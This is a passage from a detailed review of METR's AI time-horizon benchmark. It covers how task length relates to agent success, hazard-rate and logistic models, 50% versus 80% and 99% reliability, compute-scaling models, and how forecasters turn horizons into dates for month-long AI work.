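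METR could test a narrower version of this worry, because about 15% of its tasks are public and the rest are private. Removing the public tasks changed most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems in general. The drop more likely shows that the sample is too small, since a few problems moved the leading system's horizon by about three quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at 131 days per doubling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also criticises the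 shortage of long tasks, and adds that METR's chart hides how wide the intervals are.

shash42 had one more objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. The blogger reproduced it from each system's overall accuracy alone, with a fixed steepness and no information about which tasks the system had passed. The demonstration is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, the share that a system passes corresponds directly to a horizon, whatever curve one fits. A METR employee replied that many different curves produce the same exponential trend. And nothing in the method fixes the dates on which systems get better. Had every improvement taken twice as long to arrive, the doubling time would have been twice as long too.

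A more serious problem for long forecasts is that, on the longer tasks that matter for them, task length predicts AI success much less well than the published figure suggests. shash42 suspected that human time predicted success well only because of the SWAA tasks, which take people seconds. In the comments, a reader repeated the calculation without those tasks. Average success still fell by between 7 and 8 percentage points with each doubling of human time, but human time accounted for only about half of the variation in success, down from 83%.

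### Why the doubling time is steadier

Most of the errors above change every system's horizon by a roughly similar factor, which leaves the slope of the trend line almost unchanged. ErnestScribbler's changes to the doubling time are no more than 10%, or 13 days out of 131, so the predicted date for reaching a threshold five doublings away would move by about two months at most.

The reanalysis could not test whether stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. For illustration, if the people who did the 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 4-minute tasks, a typical person would need 16 hours for the long tasks. Systems that progressed from the short tasks to the long ones would then have gained 7.9 doublings instead of the 6.9 that METR recorded, and the true doubling time would be about 114 days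 rather than the measured 131.

Barry's correction for noise also affects estimates of recent growth much more than estimates of long-term growth, because it hardly changes the 50% horizons of any system before Opus 4.5. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 138 days, or about every 151 days if Opus 4.6's true figure is 7 hours 38 minutes. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6, the same correction lengthens the doubling time from about three and a half months to five and a half. Claims that growth sped up or slowed down over the past half-year therefore rely on the least certain points on the chart. *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first suggestion of faster growth, a doubling every three to five months from 2024, was based on only six systems.

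The slope also depends on what is measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems with people instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. Human success also falls as tasks get longer, and the post defines a system's horizon as the task length at which its success rate equals the human rate. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the post predicts that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

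Much of that speed arises because the human and AI curves fall at similar rates. They therefore meet at a shallow angle, and a small rise in one moves the meeting point a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI curve, a steady doubling every 6.8 months becomes a doubling every 1.9 months with no additional progress. The human curve is also uncertain, because an employee with a deadline might persist where a contractor gives up. The measure is suited to predicting when AI will outperform METR's contractors on METR's tasks, but its doubling time can't replace METR's in a forecast based on a one-month horizon.

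### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

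As before, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each system has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all of them. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise quickly or slowly but never fall, and the data determine its shape.

METR had already written in January that this kind of curve would be better for estimating 80% horizons, but it wanted a method that readers could easily follow. Barry fitted a separate flexible curve to each system, and these curves predicted no better than the simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian's version probably succeeds because all 26 systems share one curve, which leaves far less to estimate.

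The fitted f rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average barely harder for AI than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Systems crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024), whose horizon Lee estimates at 40 minutes.

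Nguyen and Fithian fitted a second version using item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability together. This version accounts for the fact that a system's repeated runs on a task tend to agree. If those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results would.

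In cross-validation, both versions scored better than the simple formula on all twelve measures the two statisticians used. Much of the improvement comes from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it is too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the finding hardly changes today's horizons.

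*BRIDGE* (2026), another analysis of METR's tasks with item response theory, found that difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. This is compatible with the flat stretch, which covers only four of the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. A straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong there. *BRIDGE* also uses its line in reverse, to estimate from a task's difficulty how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. That should work badly within the flat stretch, because tasks of 3 and 25 minutes get similar difficulty estimates.

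The problem with a straight-line forecast is that it treats every future doubling as an equal step in difficulty. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours, and the one-month threshold of 167 hours is two and a half doublings beyond them. If difficulty keeps rising with task length at its average rate, those doublings would take about 11 months, at 131 days each. They would take about five months if difficulty rose half as fast and 21 months if it rose twice as fast. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the present pattern. They also warn that the usual checks on the simple formula would not reveal a new range of task lengths where difficulty levels off or rises steeply.

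Their last result partly supports the trend. They plotted each system's ability, α, on a suitable scale, and the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Ability depends on a system's results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's straight line can therefore be read as steady growth in ability at software tasks, and extending it some way is reasonable. Converting that ability into hours is more doubtful, and a forecast of month-long projects requires the conversion for tasks longer than any in TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues' longer tasks in TH2 could be used to estimate part of that conversion.

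### Four curves through the same points

Even with a perfect scale, a forecaster has to assume a shape for growth over time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four shapes on the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Moss used Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrow it to those that fit the data. In all four models, a system's ability depends on its release date, and a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount.

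For each curve, the table gives Moss's average dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, each with a 95% probability range that assumes the curve is correct. He chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project uses it in its forecast of an automated coder, an AI system that could take over the coding work of an AI company.

| Curve | How the horizon grows | One month | 125 years |
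|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponentially: every doubling takes the same time | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponentially: each doubling takes less time than the last | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | Slower or faster than exponentially, as the data require | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
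| Saturating | Along an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

To compare the fits, Moss estimated how well each curve would predict a result left out of the data and added up the scores over all the results. The totals differed by at most about six points, which he treats as a tie, and the average errors of the predicted probabilities were nearly the same. Leaving out one result tests whether a curve can fill a gap among existing systems, and all four curves can do that, including the one that is about to level off. The tie is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it may appear.

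The dates that the three rising curves give for a one-month horizon differ by only ten months, about as much as the uncertainty within each curve. For a 125-year horizon, they differ by more than two and a half years. That horizon is 1,500 times longer, or another ten and a half doublings, so acceleration has much more time to add up. The choice between exponential and superexponential growth therefore matters little for a near threshold, but for a distant one it may matter more than everything METR has measured. The data also don't exclude the saturating curve, which gives no date.

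Moss's month also seems to be longer than METR's. His linear curve doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's little over five hours in November 2025 to METR's 167 working hours in about September 2027, a year before Moss's date. If Moss used a calendar month of about 730 hours, that would explain nine months of the twelve-month gap. Comparing published dates for "month-long tasks" therefore requires checking which kind of month each forecaster used.

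Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that he would expect a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older systems, the differences between the curves shrank further, to about three points. None of the smooth curves fits the older results very well, because the trend has a visible kink in 2024. Moss had also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date, but the data did not move his estimate of that date from his starting assumptions.

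Results from later in 2026 don't show which curve is right either. Starting from Opus 4.5, Moss's constant doubling time gives a horizon of about 37 hours for November 2026, and an accelerating curve that matches his quadratic dates gives about 50. The horizon reported that month was "about a work week", but it was measured on a new task suite, and the previous change of suite had moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The two forecasts will have to differ by much more before METR's measurements can distinguish them.

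### The dispute over 80% reliability

Moss also claimed that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten. Because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, he distinguished the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty from the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random. The second is shorter, because at high success rates hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published a horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second.

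Kwa and Barry answered that METR's curve already comes closer to the second definition, because METR fits it to all tasks of each length, both hard and easy. Moss accepted that he had been wrong about METR's method but did not withdraw his own estimates. Barry had also built a Bayesian version. Using the second definition, he got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems.

Barry suspects that the tasks without measured human times explain the difference. If a researcher guessed two hours for a job that really takes eight, Moss's analysis treats it as an unusually difficult two-hour task. Many such errors make difficulty look more variable than it is, which shortens the horizon for a random task. Barry estimated the variation only from tasks that people had completed. His explanation is plausible because many of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times, but he was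 guessing from a quick look at Moss's code, and neither of them had refitted the other's version to check it.

The predicted dates depend heavily on how the horizon is defined. If growth is exponential, Moss's 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for a random task. For the newest system in the comparison, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's figure for a random task was about 5 minutes. Barry's results suggest doubling METR's figure to nearly an hour and a half, which is four doublings above Moss's estimate, or about a year and a half of progress at the rate Moss found.

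## Theories of why longer tasks fail more often and why horizons grow

Several growth curves fit METR's results about equally well, so anyone who extends the trend needs another reason to choose one. An explanation of why AI systems fail at long tasks, and why newer systems fail less often, might provide that reason. It would also help clarify how much people who need a system to succeed nearly every time can infer from its 50% horizon.

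### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord supposed that this rate stays the same from the beginning of a task to the end. If a system gets through each minute's worth of human work with probability c, it gets through t minutes with probability c multiplied by itself t times. The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which that product equals one half, which gives

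S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so h is the system's half-life. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to a hazard of about one in a thousand per minute of human work.

Under this formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that AI systems are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

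Ord's formula has one adjustable number where METR's has two. He drew it over METR's charts and judged that it fitted about as well, but he called the result suggestive and asked for a formal test. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the ratios that Kwa and colleagues reported ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and if noise alone explained the gap, some should have been above 0.32 as well.

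Even a good fit would not prove the mechanism. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative explanation based on chess ratings, in which a player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the combined strength of both players. If the system's strength is h and the task's is t, the chance of success is h ÷ (h + t), which is METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 1. This model treats a long task as a stronger opponent, with no accumulation of errors, and the post argues that it explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

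### Whether the hazard changes during a task

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An outside reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so a system that gets through the early part is less likely to fail later. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer systems had a lower hazard at every point of a task, but their k was nearly the same as that of older systems, so the hazard fell in much the same pattern.

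The table compares four curves for a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The third is a METR-style logistic curve whose 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | Success on a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 minutes | 3.9 hours | 10% | under 0.01% |
| Logistic, steepness 1 | 7 minutes | 3 hours | 23% | 7% |
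| Logistic, 80% horizon one fifth | 3.5 minutes | 2.4 hours | 26% | 9% |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | 37 seconds | 1.8 hours | 24% | 3% |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree at 12 hours and stay fairly close at 80%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. Both fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, so the data can't show which is right. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic's. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

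In a November 2026 preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao argues that a falling horizon curve does not show that the hazard falls during a task, because the curve also reflects differences between tasks and no amount of such data can separate the two. Suppose, for illustration, that half the tasks of every length are easy for a system, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. The system will complete 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 73% at one hour would imply 53% at two hours and 28% at four. The actual decline is slower, as though the hazard fell during each task, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as length increases. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.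 Zhao also proves that METR's logistic curves are compatible even with hazards that rise during each task.

Running each task more than once can show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, the system completes a one-hour task twice in a row 58% of the time, as often as it completes a single two-hour task. The two rates must match if the hazard is constant, because both require two hours of work without a failure. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be safer than the first hour of a fresh attempt, so a single task with the same success rate as two one-hour runs would be longer than two hours. If the hazard rose, that task would be shorter than two hours.

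Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no system whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For the five strongest systems tested on TH1, the results pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence from TH1.1 was weaker. Results pointed to a rising hazard for three of five strong systems when Zhao compared runs from different batches, and for none of ten systems when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

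The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. If something other than the task's difficulty makes a system's runs agree, such as a shared fault in the testing setup, a constant hazard will look like a rising one. A "rising hazard" may also only mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need for it. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths to address this. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, which Zhao reports having checked. Even so, the invented example above is enough to show that a flattening curve doesn't imply a falling hazard.

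*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is one of the few experiments that vary a task's length directly. It tested nine small or older models on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of nodes, inspecting each node to find the next. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four steps, in 87% with eight, and in 13% with sixteen. If the hazard, or chance of failing at each step, had been constant, 87% success at eight steps would have become 76% at sixteen, so the hazard seems to have risen sharply. On the other tasks, reducing the text the model had to keep in view made success fall faster, which suggests that the number of steps caused the failures rather than the amount of text.

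Mittal's other figures are less useful. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, but this average includes runs that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure a hazard rate. The paper also projects 42% success over eight steps from an accuracy of 61% per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

### Whether 50% is too low a bar

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, Marcus (2026) objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. He is right about the 50% level. A system with a 12-hour horizon at that level may be 99% reliable only on ten-minute tasks, or only on 37-second tasks, and a company that wants to run it unsupervised needs to know which.

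The objection is weaker for predicting dates. As long as the success curve keeps its shape from one system to the next, requiring 99% reliability adds a fixed delay, as requiring 80% does. Assuming constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated delays of about one year for 80% reliability, two years for 90% and four years for 99%, with two more years for each additional nine. With the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, the delay for 99% reliability is 26 months under constant hazard, 33 under the logistic curve in the table and 44 under the Weibull. A forecaster can therefore estimate when highly reliable performance will arrive, but has to allow a year and a half for uncertainty about the curve's shape, on top of all other uncertainties.

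The nearly equal doubling times at 50% and 80%, and the success of Barry's curve with a single steepness, suggest that the shape has stayed roughly constant. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an exception. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 50% horizon had jumped well above the trend, while its 80% horizon lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. METR's staff had warned that the 50% figure was noisy, which may explain the difference. If the jump was real, reliable performance had started to fall further behind the 50% horizon, and forecasts that assume a fixed delay between the two would give dates that are too early. Nobody has measured 99% horizons well enough to check.

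How much reliability someone needs depends on the work. A programmer who can test the code and throw away the failures may benefit from a system that succeeds half the time, but the captain of a large ship can't use one. In METR's data, repeated runs mostly agree, so a system that has failed a task once will probably fail it again. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, in which case a system with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in three attempts 88% of the time. The 50% horizon is a reasonable basis for predicting when AI will do a kind of work that someone can easily check, but a poor one for predicting when people will be able to stop checking.

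### Why small gains in accuracy make tasks much longer

The same arithmetic of accumulated errors helps explain why horizons grow exponentially from one generation of systems to the next. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out a simple version, which they credit to Sinha and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a task has n independent steps and the system errs on each with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can complete at a success rate of q therefore has

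n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q ÷ ε

steps. At even odds, a system that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage 138, and at 99.9% about 693. A benchmark that tested single steps would record the improvement from 99% to 99.5% as almost nothing, although the length of task has doubled. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals. METR's trend therefore doesn't require sudden leaps in ability.

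The formula doesn't explain why the error rate keeps halving. Fogelson and colleagues connect this halving to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its developer uses more computing power ("compute") for training. Under one such law, named after the model Chinchilla, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the horizon would double about every three years, whereas METR measured a doubling time of seven months.

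The arithmetic probably overestimates the compute needed because it treats every small error as fatal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated from the horizons of actual models that about 4.6 times as much training compute is enough to double the horizon, not 90 times.

A system can also notice a mistake and repair it. If it errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps end in an unrepaired error, and its limit rises from 69 steps to 138. If it repairs 90% of them, the limit is 693. But repairs take extra steps. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so the number of steps in a task depends partly on the system doing it.

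The evidence that models correct their own mistakes is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without an external check. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 27% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected only 17%, presumably because its remaining errors were harder to spot. These results may not apply to METR's tasks, because the models are several generations old and a programming system can run its code and read the error message.

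Another explanation is that horizons grow because systems are trained on more data. On this account, longer tasks require more separate skills, and a system fails when it reaches a step too unlike anything it has practised. Suppose the share of such steps shrinks as a power law in the amount of relevant data. If developers increase the data exponentially, that share falls exponentially and horizons grow exponentially. The cost of computer chips fell in a similar way as more were produced.

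This account fits two facts that random slips don't explain well. A system that lacks a skill should fail the same task every time, and repeated runs of a task do mostly give the same result. Horizons should also be longest where companies can easily generate practice problems, and they are far longer for programming than for navigating a graphical interface. But the account doesn't obviously predict METR's finding of similar exponential growth in other domains, where practice problems should be harder to produce. It also can't yet be used to predict dates, because nobody outside the companies knows how much relevant data they use or how fast that amount is growing.

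### The case for ever-faster growth

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. Their main argument is that a system that could do everything a person can do, however long it took the person, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

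More intuitively, going from a one-hour task to a ten-hour task may require many new skills, such as planning and keeping track of earlier decisions, but someone who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a ten-year project. If AI systems acquire skills at a steady rate, their time horizons should double faster as they get longer.

Even a modest acceleration changes long forecasts enormously. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

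4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9²) + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time, that happens after 20 months. The table gives the waiting time in months from a horizon of 40 hours.

| Horizon reached | Doublings | Constant doubling time | 10% less each time | 20% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours, about a working month | 2 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
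| About 20 working years | 10 | 40 | 26 | 18 |
| About 21,000 working years | 20 | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| Infinite | – | never | 40 | 20 |

Acceleration shortens the wait for a horizon of 20 working years by one to two years, but no theory establishes whether the rate of acceleration is 10%, 20% or zero.

The argument from infinity also depends on defining the horizon relative to human performance, since only a horizon defined that way has to become infinite when AI catches up. METR defines it as the task length at which a system's own success rate falls to 50%. People's success rates fall with length too. According to Ord, the people METR timed had a success rate of about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, and still above 20% at 12 hours. By METR's measure, then, people have finite horizons, and an AI system could match them with a finite horizon.

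METR's definition gives strange results for very long tasks because it counts only the time of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but mathematicians had been failing at it for more than three centuries, so calling it a seven-year task understates its difficulty. A system that solved half of all problems like that one might already be better than any person. This suggests that human-level ability corresponds to some large but finite horizon on METR's scale, which a steady exponential could reach. Accepting the argument from infinity can even make a forecast later, because anyone who had thought a finite horizon sufficient would now have to wait for an infinite one.

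According to the argument from skills, each doubling of task length adds less difficulty as tasks get longer. The data can partly test this. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stayed flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which points the other way, because the doublings after that stretch were harder than those within it. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose about evenly with each doubling up to the longest tasks. Supporters can fairly reply that they mean tasks that take weeks or years, but METR has no tasks that long, so the claim has no direct evidence.

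Better error repair would be a more concrete reason to expect acceleration. Suppose a system's basic error rate stays the same, but the share of errors it repairs rises from zero by ten percentage points a year. Its horizon doubles after 5 years, when it repairs 50% of errors, again after another 2.5 years, when it repairs 75%, and again after another 1.25 years. Steady progress in one ability would make the horizon grow faster and faster. This assumes that progress stays steady up to 100%, which is doubtful because the last errors are likely to be the hardest to notice.

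Growth could also speed up because AI contributes to AI research. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons would reach about six months by early 2028 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, and guessed that such systems could roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies. Trials and company records are needed to tell whether AI has begun to speed up research, because a faster horizon trend might have other causes.

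### The case for slower growth

One of those other causes is reinforcement learning, which, according to the same post, produced a large but temporary gain. When companies used only a small part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, they could multiply that part very quickly. A company that starts at 10% can increase it tenfold by moving over the rest of its training compute, but only once. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute.

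The post expected growth to slow during 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling time. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. News reports on METR's November 2026 update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no such slowdown yet, although a line fitted over several years could miss a change in the last few months.

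Letting models work longer on each problem may be another source of temporary gains. According to the post, Ord thinks this has driven most of the recent progress. Fogelson and colleagues, citing other work by Ord, note that the extra computing has lengthened METR horizons, but with sharply diminishing returns. If Ord is right, growth should return to its earlier pace once companies reach the most they are willing to spend on each task.

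Limits on money, chips and electricity would affect every kind of scaling. The post puts the financial limit at around 2030, after which further growth at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. Marcus lists energy and chips among the resources that may run short. He compares extending METR's trend to predicting that a baby who doubled its weight in four months will become a trillion-pound adult. The comparison is a fair warning against extending any exponential indefinitely, but it doesn't show when growth will slow, and a forecast that needs only two more doublings could still come true before it does.

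### A model that ties horizons to computing power

To estimate a date, someone has to say how strongly horizons depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues do this with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon and C is training compute. A measures the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. The second equation describes how fast A improves. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much those experiments help, and b is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

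Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^b. That ratio can stay constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the horizon's growth rate is

γ · (1 + λ/b) · g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI. Together these make the horizon's growth rate about 0.89 times that of compute. This agrees with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate. If γ and λ/b stay constant and the growth rate of compute halves, a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

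To test whether γ is constant, the researchers used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, which limits the test, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

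The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its spending, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than extending the trend would suggest. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further from one month when the slowdown starts. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer still, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late rather than two.

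The model assumes that compute limits research and labour doesn't, so more or better researchers would achieve little without more chips to run their experiments on. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%. A large supply of AI researchers might change the result a great deal, but the model excludes that possibility from the start. It therefore can't be used as evidence against people who expect AI to accelerate its own development, because they disagree with its assumption about compute.

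The recent data are a more immediate problem. The growth rate of horizons roughly doubled in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that the cost of compute had not begun to grow faster, so the two are less closely linked than the equations require. At the seven-month doubling time the model starts from, o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 would have reached a 40-hour work week in about November 2027. News reports credited the best systems with roughly that horizon a year earlier.

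If those reports are right, two more doublings at 131 days each would bring the first one-month horizon in the summer of 2027, too early for a compute slowdown in 2028 to affect it. The horizon at 80% success is one fifth as long, so it would reach one month around the middle of 2028, when the projected slowdown would have only just begun. The 99% horizon would not reach one month until about 2030 even without a slowdown, so a compute shortage would mainly delay highly reliable month-long work.

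## How forecasters turn a time horizon into a date

A forecaster who settles on a growth rate can turn today's time horizon into a date with the formula from the first section:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Forecasters use a logarithm to calculate how many times the current horizon must double to reach a chosen threshold, then multiply that number by the doubling time to get the number of months remaining. Published dates differ because forecasters choose different thresholds and disagree about whether each doubling will take as long as the last.

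### A month of work and a year of work

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A work month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4. The table shows how long these doublings would take at three doubling times: 3.6 months, the figure in news reports of METR's November 2026 results; a round 4 months; and 7 months, the figure from METR's original study.

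| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 14 months (April 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |

May 2028 appears twice, for a month of work at the slowest rate and for a year of work at the fastest. Two forecasters can therefore give the same date while disagreeing about how fast AI is improving and what it will be able to do by then.

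The starting point matters less. News reports gave a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week, for November 2026. A one-month horizon is two doublings from there, so if each doubling takes 3.6 or 4 months, it arrives in July 2027, two or three months later than in the table.

Some errors in the level are much larger than that. A tenfold error in either the current horizon or the threshold shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at a four-month doubling time and 23 months at a seven-month one. Errors of this size are realistic because horizons vary so much with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four, and now considers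 a factor well above 100 plausible. The same post estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite. At four months per doubling, the forecast date for a month-long task is therefore nearly two years earlier if the task is easy to check than if it is ordinary internal work.

Whether a tenfold error in the measured horizon matters more than uncertainty about the growth rate depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose a forecaster can't decide between doubling times of four and seven months. If the threshold is a month of work, the choice moves the date by 11 months, slightly less than the tenfold error does at the faster rate. If the threshold is a year of work, the choice moves the date by 22 months. The two effects are equal when the threshold is about 22 times the current horizon. Beyond that, a forecaster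 gains more from a better estimate of the growth rate than from a better measurement of today's systems.

### METR's one-month forecast

Kwa and colleagues made this calculation in 2025, but started from their fitted trend line instead of the latest system, OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon well above the line. Starting from o3 gives a one-month horizon in early 2029, whereas starting from the line gives mid-2029.

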